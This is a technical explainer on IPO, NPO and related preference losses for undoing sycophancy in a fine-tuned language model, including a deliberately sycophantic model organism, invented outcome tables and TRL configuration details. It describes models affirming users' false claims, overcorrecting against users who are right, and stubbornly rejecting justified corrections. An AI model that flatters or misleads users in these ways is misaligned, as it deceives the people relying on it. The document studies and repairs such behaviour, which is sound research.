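# IPO and NPO: when preference losses invert a learned behaviour and when they only suppress it

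## The task: changing a behaviour a model has already learned

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) and Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO) are methods for further training a language model to change a behaviour it has already learned. IPO uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, while NPO uses only bad responses. Each is a loss function, a formula that computes a single number from the model's current probabilities. Training reduces that number through many small adjustments to the model's weights.

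A model fine-tuned to agree with whatever the user says will agree, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This habit is usually called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm the user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with facts or sound judgment, and adds that it often grows stronger after training on human preferences (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta adjusted their feedback on a text to the preferences the user had mentioned.

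*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a blog post, describes a real version of this example. The blogger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 3,236 flattering answers to prompts built from factual questions, and its overall sycophancy rate rose from 0.256 to 0.467. Researchers call a model that has been given a fault on purpose a model organism. Because the rate before the fault is on record, a repair can be measured against it.

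### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of their logarithms:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\pi$ is the model. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response.

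Real responses are longer, so their log-probabilities are much lower. In *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, a later post in the same series, the log-probability of the honest responses fell from −154 to −256 during one training run. The starting value of −154 is no cause for concern, because any exact wording of a paragraph is extremely improbable, but the fall is. Every extra token lowers the sum, so it is awkward to compare responses of different lengths. Following one response through training avoids that problem.

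Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small, selected set of examples, changing its weights to make the example responses more probable. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so raising the probability of agreement lowers the total probability of other responses. The model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made on one kind of prompt can spread to others. In the blogger's experiment, the training data contained only agreement with false facts, yet the rate at which the model flattered bad arguments rose from 3% to 39%, while its rate of wrongly approving mathematics fell from 7% to 4%. A repair changes the same weights and can spread just as unevenly, so its effect on the training prompts is a poor guide to its effect on other prompts.

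### Preference pairs, the reference model and the margin

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. For the agreeing model, the preferred response corrects the user ("No, the capital is Canberra") and the dispreferred one agrees ("Yes, Sydney is the capital"). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known loss for such pairs, DPO:

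$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $y_w$ is the preferred response (it "wins") and $y_l$ the dispreferred one (it "loses").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from just before this training began.
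- $\Delta(y)$ is the change in a response's log-probability since the reference model.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant. The smaller it is, the further the two changes must move apart before the loss flattens out.
- $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. After the minus sign and the logarithm, a large positive number inside the brackets gives a loss near zero, and a negative one gives a high loss.
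- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The margin is the change for the preferred response minus the change for the dispreferred response, so the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})$. Two invented training runs on the Sydney prompt illustrate this.

| | Reference model | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correcting response | −12 | −10 | −14 |
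| Log-probability of the agreeing response | −6 | −9 | −13 |
| Margin | 0 | 2 − (−3) = 5 | −2 − (−7) = 5 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.47 in both runs. In run B, however, the correcting response has become less probable, which is called likelihood displacement. The correction has not overtaken the agreement in either run, because it started 6 behind and needs a margin above 6 to get ahead. A positive margin means that the correction has gained on the agreement relative to the reference model, but it may still be the less probable response.

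Each DPO step pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. Rafailov and colleagues show that the strength of the push depends on how badly the model still orders the pair. In the example, the weight on the push is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 at a margin of 5. It would be below 0.01 at a margin of 50, but it does not reach zero at any finite margin.

The choice of reference model determines what a margin of zero means. Rafailov and colleagues use the model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In a repair, that is normally the model with the bad habit, as it was in the blogger's experiment, so a margin of zero means that the balance between the two responses has not changed. A developer who still had the model from before the habit could use that as the reference instead. The sycophantic model would then typically start with a negative margin, and zero would mean that the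 old balance had returned.

### Where IPO and NPO differ from DPO

IPO keeps the pairs and the margin but uses a squared loss, which pulls the margin to a fixed finite target. When one response wins every comparison in the data, DPO's best solution gives the other zero probability, however strongly the developer meant to keep the model near its reference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed IPO to avoid this.

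NPO lowers the probability of bad responses relative to the reference model, without specifying good responses to replace them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Negative Preference Optimization* by removing the preferred response from the DPO loss. They wanted a way to make a model forget part of its training data.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) calls the same IPO "identity policy optimisation". Unrelated methods share the abbreviation, including interior-point policy optimisation, an algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. The loss function is a more reliable way to recognise the method than the name. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write DPO and IPO as two functions of the same margin, a logistic one for DPO and a squared one for IPO.

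In this report, a *relational* loss depends only on how two responses compare, as in DPO and IPO, while a *punitive* loss only penalises bad responses, as in NPO. Neither term is standard.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the model originally agreed with half of users' false claims, and the fine-tuning raised this to 90%. A developer now tries to undo the increase. All the rates below are invented.

| | User wrong: agrees | User wrong: corrects | User wrong: anything else | User right: contradicts | Accuracy on neutral prompts |
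|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the habit | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 62% |
| With the habit | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 61% |
| Suppression | 50% | 8% | 42% | 3% | 48% |
| Return to the earlier rate | 50% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 62% |
| Inversion | 10% | 85% | 5% | 6% | 61% |
| Overcorrection | 10% | 85% | 5% | 40% | 60% |

**Suppression** means that the learned behaviour becomes rarer, whatever replaces it. Here the replacement is mostly evasion, changes of subject and broken text.

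**Return to the earlier rate** means the behaviour is as common as it was before anyone trained it in. In this example, the corrections have also come back.

**Inversion** means that the opposite response becomes more probable than the learned one on prompts where it used to be less probable. It is defined for individual prompts, so an average can hide it. Even in the "return" row, the model now responds with a correction to some prompts on which the sycophantic model agreed.

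**Overcorrection** means that the model also shows the opposite behaviour in cases where it is wrong. For example, when a user correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, the model says the capital is somewhere else.

The outcomes overlap. The last three all make false agreement rarer than it was when the model had the habit, so each includes suppression. It makes sense to call a result suppression alone only when none of the better outcomes has occurred.

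Which outcome counts as success depends on the aim. Zhang and colleagues define unlearning as making the model behave like one that never saw the unwanted examples. By that standard, unlearning would succeed if the agreeing model went back to endorsing half of all false claims. But a developer who wants users to hear the truth needs inversion without overcorrection. Nothing in the NPO loss specifies the earlier rate as the stopping point, so the loss does not contain the goal that the definition sets.

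### Measurements that tell the outcomes apart

The behaviour's rate alone does not distinguish every outcome in the table. False agreement is 50% in both the suppression and return rows, and 10% in both the inversion and overcorrection rows.

The rate also depends on how the test pressures the model. After the blogger trained the sycophantic Qwen model with DPO, its overall sycophancy rate was 0.268, close to the original 0.256. It gave up correct answers under challenge about as often as before it learned the habit (26%). But on the part of the test that makes direct suggestions to the model, the rate was still 0.447, compared with 0.393 originally.

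For matters of opinion, agreement with one statement may not be sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of each topic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and rejected the reverse claim about as often, so its agreement reflected a stable preference for books rather than flattery.

Measuring the rate of the opposite behaviour takes two tests, one with users who are wrong and one with users who are right. Corrections of wrong users distinguish a return or an inversion from suppression, while contradictions of users who are right reveal overcorrection. Buchan reduced sycophancy by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it writes and leaves the weights unchanged. On well-established facts, the model already agreed with false statements less than 6% of the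 time, so a test of false statements alone showed nothing notable. But its agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. A fine-tuned model might behave differently, but a test of false statements alone could miss overcorrection with any method.

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, use the term "overcorrection bias" for models that too often reject users who are factually correct. They also mention that models can stubbornly defend wrong answers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this second fault directly after DPO training in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They counted how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user merely suggests a wrong one (an unjustified change), and how often it corrects a wrong answer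 when given a reference note with evidence (a justified correction). On one fact-checking dataset, DPO training to resist user pressure cut Llama-3.1-8B's unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points and its justified corrections by 53.7. On a dataset of questions about obscure entities, the same kind of training cut unjustified changes by 41.9 points, while justified corrections rose by 9.6. This training can therefore reduce unjustified changes without reducing justified corrections, at least sometimes, but checking whether a given run has done so requires measuring justified corrections as well.

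Other recent work supports this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that adopt a user's position less often also tend to adopt a reliable source's position less often. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pushback regressive, and a change from wrong to right progressive. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds and letting the model write full replies, because caving and self-correction look like a single tendency when the model can't finish its reasoning. A test that cuts replies short could therefore make a selective repair look like a general resistance to changing answers.

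Accuracy on neutral prompts, which are the same questions without a user's opinion attached, shows whether the model can still answer at all. In *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, this accuracy was 0.616 for the original model and 0.466 after a run with IPO. The blogger also tracked how much worse the model did under pressure than on plain questions. After that run the figure was −0.035, because the plain answers had become worse than the pressured ones. Read alone, it would suggest that the model was immune to pressure. In the invented table, the suppression row's 48% accuracy on neutral prompts is a similar warning sign. But suppression can leave this accuracy intact if the model becomes evasive only when a user states an opinion.

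The log-probabilities of both responses take the least extra computation to measure, because training already computes them. A developer has to look at them separately, because the margin alone is not enough to tell run A from run B. If the log-probability of the agreeing response falls and that of the correcting response also falls or stays the same, the evidence so far suggests suppression. If the correcting response becomes more likely than the agreeing one on the same prompt, and the two are of similar length, that pair has inverted. To catch overcorrection, a developer has to score a second set of pairs in which the user is right and agreement is the better response. The training data will often contain no such pairs.

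These numbers cover only the wordings in the dataset. "Yes, Sydney is the capital" can become very improbable while "That's correct, it's Sydney" keeps most of its probability. Detecting this requires sampling responses from the model.

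## Training on pairs with IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO's finite target for data in which one response always wins. Repair datasets are normally like this, because the developer always marks the correction as preferred and the agreement as dispreferred.

### Why DPO's pull towards the reference model fades

DPO builds on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which every response has a score $r$ and a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. DPO replaces the score difference with $\beta$ times the margin.

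Suppose raters prefer the correction to the agreement in 80% of comparisons. Since $\sigma(1.39) = 0.8$, the DPO loss is lowest where $\beta$ times the margin equals 1.39. The margin is then 13.9 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1.39 when $\beta$ is 1, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model nearer to its reference, as the developer intended.

If raters prefer the correction every time, no finite score difference is large enough to match that rate, because $\sigma$ approaches 1 without reaching it. The best margin is therefore infinite for every value of $\beta$, so DPO's best solution gives the agreement zero probability.

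Small datasets make this worse. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% when there are only a few comparisons, and a dataset that contains each pair once always shows 100%. When the pairs correct a factual error, such as the wrong capital for Australia, the true preference may actually be 100%, but the developer still loses control over how far the model moves.

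In practice a DPO run ends after a finite number of steps, at a finite margin, and stopping early can limit the damage. Older forms of RLHF have another protection, which DPO lacks, because they first train a separate reward model to score responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models tend to underfit, so they give finite scores even to responses that always win. With finite scores, the pull towards the reference model still has some effect.

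### From the general objective to a squared loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from an objective that covers RLHF, DPO and IPO:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

- $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$.
- $y$ comes from the model in training, and $y'$ comes from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset.
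- $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. It sets how much a higher chance of winning is worth.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical.
- $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model, as $\beta$ does in DPO.

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$, and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. A tiny improvement to a response that already wins nearly every comparison therefore counts as much as a large improvement to an average one.

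IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, which gives it its name. The first rise now counts about 30 times as much as the second, and no response can score above 1.

The general objective has a known solution, in which each response's reference probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its average value of $\Psi$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(p^*(y \succ y'))\big]\Big)$$

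For IPO, the average inside the exponential is simply the response's win rate against the dataset, $p^*(y \succ \mu)$. Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting removes the unknown constant of proportionality. What remains is the best margin between them:

$$m^*(y, y') = \frac{p^*(y \succ \mu) - p^*(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this margin can never exceed $1/\tau$. That is the finite limit that DPO lacks.

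A developer usually knows which response won each recorded comparison, but not the win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss on single comparisons is minimized by the same policy as a squared loss on win rates. Let $m$ be the margin of the first response over the second. The loss on one comparison is $(m - 1/\tau)^2$ if the first response won and $m^2$ if it lost.

Each preference pair enters twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the pair contributes $(m - 1/\tau)^2$. With the dispreferred response first, the margin is $-m$ and the contribution is $m^2$. The average of the two is

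$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(m - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\big)^2 + m^2\Big] = \Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term does not depend on the model, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right], \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

The target margin is $1/(2\tau)$, halfway between $1/\tau$ for a win and zero for a loss. It is 50 when $\tau$ is 0.01, 5 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 0.5 when $\tau$ is 1. A target of 5 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's becomes $e^5 \approx 148$ times what it was under the reference model. The formula in the published paper also multiplies the square by $\tau$, which changes the size of the gradient but not the target.

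### The bandit examples

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the two losses on bandit problems, where there is no prompt and the model is just a probability for each of a few options.

The simplest example has two options, a reference model that gives each 50%, and a first option that always beats the second. DPO's best solution gives the first option 100% for every $\tau$. IPO's best solution gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 99.3% when $\tau$ is 0.1, 62% when $\tau$ is 1 and 51% when $\tau$ is 10. The factor of one half in IPO's target comes from the difference between the options' win rates against an even mixture of the two. The first option beats the second and ties with itself, so its win rate is 3/4. The second option's win rate is 1/4, so the difference is 1/2.

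In another example, they trained a policy on recorded comparisons between three options: $a$ beat $b$, $b$ beat $c$ and $a$ beat $c$. They ran 18,000 steps with each loss and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. DPO converged on always choosing $a$ at every regularisation strength, while IPO kept some probability on all three options when $\tau$ was large.

The three comparisons also show that IPO can't always reach its target. If $a$ leads $b$ by 5 and $b$ leads $c$ by 5, then $a$ must lead $c$ by 10, yet the target for that pair is also 5. The sampled loss above is lowest when the margin is 3.3 for each neighbouring pair and 6.7 for $a$ over $c$. A dataset with one pair per prompt avoids this direct conflict, although pairs on different prompts still compete through the shared weights.

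Two further examples are less convincing as printed. One is meant to show that DPO removes an option that never wins, whereas IPO reduces its probability only gradually as $\tau$ falls. That option is $c$, but the printed dataset compares only $a$ and $b$. Both losses have zero gradient with respect to the score of $c$, so its probability would stay at one third. The dataset may be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes an option that appears in the data and loses.

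The other has four options with a table of win probabilities. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at $\tau = 0.1$ IPO favours the fourth option, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favours the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. They attribute the difference to the large reward that log-odds give to a 99% win rate. But in the printed table, the fourth option also has the higher average log-odds against an opponent chosen uniformly at random from the four (0.82 against 0.60), so the log-odds objective would favour it too.

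The two-option result follows directly from the formulas, so the case for a finite target does not depend on these two examples. None of the examples involves a language model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work. The examples therefore support the claim that IPO controls the margin, but they don't show whether a language model with the right margin behaves well.

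### The gradient

Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient. The reference model is frozen, so the margin depends on the weights only through the current log-probabilities of the two responses. It rises by 1 when the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 1, and falls by 1 when that of the dispreferred response does. The chain rule then gives, for one pair,

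$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{IPO}} = 2\Big(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

In the gradient of the IPO loss, the log-probabilities of the two responses have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. With a target of 5 and a margin of 0, the coefficient is −10 for the preferred response (the correction) and +10 for the dispreferred one (the agreement). A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the log-probability of the correction up and that of the agreement down.

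At a margin of 4 the coefficients have shrunk to −2 and +2, and at 5 both are zero. At 6 they are +2 and −2, so the next step pushes the correction's probability down and the agreement's up. A pair's margin can overshoot 5 because a step was too large or because training on other prompts raised it.

The equal coefficients multiply the gradients of two different responses, which can differ in size and point in similar directions, so the responses' probabilities can change by different amounts. For example, "No, the capital is Canberra" and "Yes, the capital is Sydney" share several words. A step that makes "the capital is" less probable in the agreeing response can also make it less probable in the correction, even though the loss pushes the correction's probability up. Whether the preferred response becomes more probable therefore depends on the model and the pair as well as the loss, and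 later experiments have measured drops in the probability of both responses.

### What the loss leaves open

The IPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. The two invented results below start from the earlier Sydney example, with the correction at −12 and the agreement at −6, and use a target of 5.

| | Result C | Result D |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the correcting response | +3 | −20 |
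| Change in the agreeing response | −2 | −25 |
| Margin | 5 | 5 |
| IPO loss | 0 | 0 |
| New log-probability of the correction | −9 | −32 |
| New log-probability of the agreement | −8 | −31 |

In result C, the correction is about 20 times as probable as before, and the agreement is about a seventh as probable. In result D, the correction has fallen to about two billionths of its former probability, and the agreement has fallen even further. The probability they lost has gone to other responses, which might be useful corrections in different words, evasions or broken text. The loss is zero in both results, so training does not push the model from D towards C.

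The agreement also remains 1 ahead in both results, so a pair can reach its target without inverting.

IPO's loss sets how far apart the log-probabilities of the two responses should move, but not where either one should end up. DPO has the same limitation, as runs A and B showed earlier.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique best solution, but they assume that the distribution behind the dataset covers every response the model can give. In an appendix, they show that without this assumption the solution may not be unique. Their example has three possible responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and data on only the first two. Any policy with the right ratio between the first two responses has the lowest possible loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

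If the first response always beats the second and $\tau$ is 0.5, that ratio is $e \approx 2.72$. Probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33% for the three responses then give the same loss as 2.7%, 1.0% and 96.3%. A repair dataset usually has only two responses per prompt, so almost everything the model could write for a given prompt is, like the third response, outside the training pair.

The sampled loss also has no separate term for the divergence from the reference model. The divergence in the general objective covers every response the model can produce, but the sampled loss measures distance from the reference only through the margin on the recorded pairs. Its finite target limits how far the two responses in a pair move apart, and the starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit any other drift from the reference model.

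### IPO and DPO at three margins

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in the coefficient on the preferred response, which is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ for DPO and $2(m - 1/(2\tau))$ for IPO. The coefficient on the dispreferred response has the same magnitude and the opposite sign. The table uses 0.1 for both $\beta$ and $\tau$.

| Margin | DPO coefficient | DPO push compared with its start | IPO coefficient | IPO push compared with its start |
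|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.050 | 100% | −10 | 100% |
| 5 | −0.038 | 76% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | −0.012 | 24% | +30 | 300%, in reverse |

At a margin of 5, IPO's gradient is zero, while DPO's is still three quarters of its initial size. At a margin of 20, DPO still widens the margin slowly, while IPO narrows it with a gradient three times its initial size.

The raw coefficients differ by a factor of 200 at the start, but IPO does not necessarily change the model 200 times as fast. Adam, the optimiser that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels a constant factor. With plain gradient descent, both this factor and the extra $\tau$ in the published formula would matter a great deal.

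The optimiser does not cancel differences in push between pairs in the same batch. At a margin of −20, a DPO pair gets 1.8 times the push of a pair at zero, and can never get more than twice that push. An IPO pair at −20 gets 5 times the push of a pair at zero, with no upper limit. If someone has swapped the labels of a pair, so that the agreement counts as preferred, that pair moves further from its target as the repair succeeds and pushes harder against it. Under DPO, its push would level off. IPO therefore protects against extreme margins but is more sensitive to pairs that conflict with the rest of the training.

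### Summed and per-token log-probabilities

In the IPO formula, the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Some software uses the average per token instead. Both versions are called IPO, but the same value of $\tau$ sets very different targets for how much the log-probabilities should change.

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. If they are summed over tokens and $\tau$ is 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats for the whole response. If they are averaged, the target is 5 nats per token, which is a summed margin of 500 nats for two responses of 100 tokens each. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred one's then has to grow by a factor of $e^{500}$, instead of $e^5 \approx 148$.

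A margin this large also forces the dispreferred response to become less likely, because no log-probability can rise above zero. If a preferred response of 100 tokens starts at −150, or −1.5 per token, it can contribute at most 1.5 to a per-token target of 5. The dispreferred response has to supply the other 3.5 by losing at least 350 nats if it is also 100 tokens long, even in the impossible case where the model writes the preferred response with certainty. A summed target of 5 doesn't require this fall, since the preferred response could meet it alone by rising from −150 to −145.

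For responses of 100 tokens, getting a summed margin of 5 from the averaged version requires a per-token target of 0.05, and therefore a $\tau$ of 10. Copying a $\tau$ of 0.1 from one implementation to the other changes the intended margin by a factor of 100.

Averaging divides each response's coefficient by its number of tokens, so the two coefficients are no longer equal in size when the responses differ in length. If the correction has 20 tokens and the agreement has 100, the push on the correction's summed log-probability is five times as large as the push on the agreement's. The push on the agreement is larger when the correction is the longer response, which is common when a model has to explain why the user is wrong.

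### What TRL documents

TRL, a widely used open-source library maintained by Hugging Face for this kind of training, offers IPO as an option in its DPO trainer. *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the current version, identifies the library's `beta` with the $\tau$ of the IPO paper. The default `beta` is 0.1, so the formula gives a target of 5. The page does not state whether that target is per response or per token.

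An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, for version 0.9.4, states more explicitly that the IPO loss averages the response's token log-likelihoods, whereas the DPO loss sums them. The page attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the paper's formula has no term for length. The page also describes `beta` as the reciprocal of the gap between the two responses. At the default `beta` of 0.1, that would make the target gap 10, but the paper's formula gives 5.

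A developer can check whether the installed version sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens by calculating the loss for one pair by hand and comparing it with the loss the library returns. The check works only after some training steps, because the margin starts at zero and both versions then give a loss of 25. If the chosen and rejected responses are 100 tokens each and their total log-probabilities have changed by +3 and −2, the summed loss is 0 and the averaged loss is $(0.05 - 5)^2 \approx 24.5$. The library's result may differ from the matching hand calculation by a constant factor.

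The current manual defines `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` as the changes in log-probability since the reference model, multiplied by `beta`, and `rewards/margins` as the average difference between them. With a `beta` of 0.1, a margin of 5 is therefore logged as 0.5. An IPO pair at its target has a logged margin of 0.5 for any `beta`, because $\beta \times 1/(2\beta)$ is always one half. This holds only if the log and the loss use the same unit. If the loss averages over tokens while the log uses sums, the logged margin at the target would be about 50 for responses of 100 tokens. The manual does not specify the unit for IPO, so a developer should establish it before interpreting 0.5 as success or 50 as a margin far above its target.

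`rewards/accuracies` is also easy to misread. It is the proportion of pairs with a positive margin, so results C and D both count as correct. `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` distinguish C from D.

Three other settings affect how IPO behaves in TRL:

- **The learning rate.** In Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published methods, IPO has a learning rate of 0.01. That value comes from the bandit experiments, where the whole policy was three or four numbers. The trainer's default for language models is 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller.
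- **The reference model.** If the developer supplies none, TRL uses the model as it was before this training began. It can also move the reference towards the current model at intervals, although this is off by default. Each such move shrinks the measured margin and restarts the push, so the total change since the original model can go well past the target.
- **Additional losses.** TRL can combine several losses with chosen weights, including the ordinary prediction loss on the preferred response. That loss is 9 in result C and 32 in result D, if it uses the summed log-probability, so adding it gives training a reason to prefer C.

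## Training on bad examples alone: gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO

Punitive losses need only bad responses, such as the false agreements that the sycophantic model should stop giving. Most research on them concerns unlearning, where the model should forget the data in the forget set and keep its performance on the examples in the retain set.

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO are common punitive losses. They all lower the log-probability of bad text, but they differ in how strongly they do so as the model becomes less likely to produce it.

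### Gradient ascent

Ordinary fine-tuning makes an example more probable by lowering the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead, which is the same as minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent is meant to undo what a model learned from an example by running training on it backwards. Ordinary training slows down as it succeeds because the prediction loss can't fall below zero, but gradient ascent has no such limit, since the example's log-probability can keep falling forever.

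The push does not weaken either. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the bad token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. This is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a simple classifier, whose output still moves by about the same amount at each step even after it no longer predicts a label.

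Zhang and colleagues call the eventual result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. On TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of invented authors, gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to one never trained on the forget set, before its output turned to gibberish. Stopping in time can prevent this, but they found no clear pattern in when to stop.

### Unlikelihood

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues proposed a different penalty in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). For a bad token with probability $p$, the loss is

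$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p)$$

The unlikelihood loss approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient on the logit is $p$. Gradient ascent has the opposite pattern, with a gradient of $1-p$ that grows as $p$ falls.

| Token probability | Gradient ascent: push on the logit | Unlikelihood: push on the logit | Ratio of the two |
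|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood is gradient ascent with each token's gradient weighted by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This weight is close to zero once a token is rare, so unlikelihood barely lowers its probability further, which removes the main cause of the collapse.

The same weight is a drawback when a developer penalises every token of a bad response. Suppose a model writing "Yes, Sydney is the capital" gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and "the" a probability of 0.99. Unlikelihood pushes more than three times as hard on "the" as on "Sydney", although only "Sydney" is wrong. A developer can penalise only the wrong tokens, but someone has to mark them first.

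### From DPO to NPO

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)])$. A forget set contains no preferred response, so Zhang and colleagues drop $\Delta(y_w)$ and multiply the result by $2/\beta$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta(y))\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

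Here $r$ is the bad response's probability divided by its reference probability, so $\log r = \Delta(y)$. The derivative of $\log(1 + e^{\beta\Delta})$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $\beta e^{\beta\Delta}/(1 + e^{\beta\Delta})$. Multiplying by $2/\beta$ cancels the $\beta$ in front. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $\Delta$ is just the gradient of the current log-probability, and

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

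Gradient ascent has the same gradient with $w = 1$. When NPO training starts, the model matches its reference, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1 and the first step is a gradient-ascent step. After that, $w$ shrinks as the bad response becomes less likely.

| $\log r$ | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
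| −50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 | below $10^{-21}$ |

The weight is always positive. IPO's gradient reverses when a pair overshoots the target, but NPO has no target, so its gradient shrinks without reversing. If training on other prompts makes the bad response more probable than it was under the reference model, the weight rises above 1, but never above 2.

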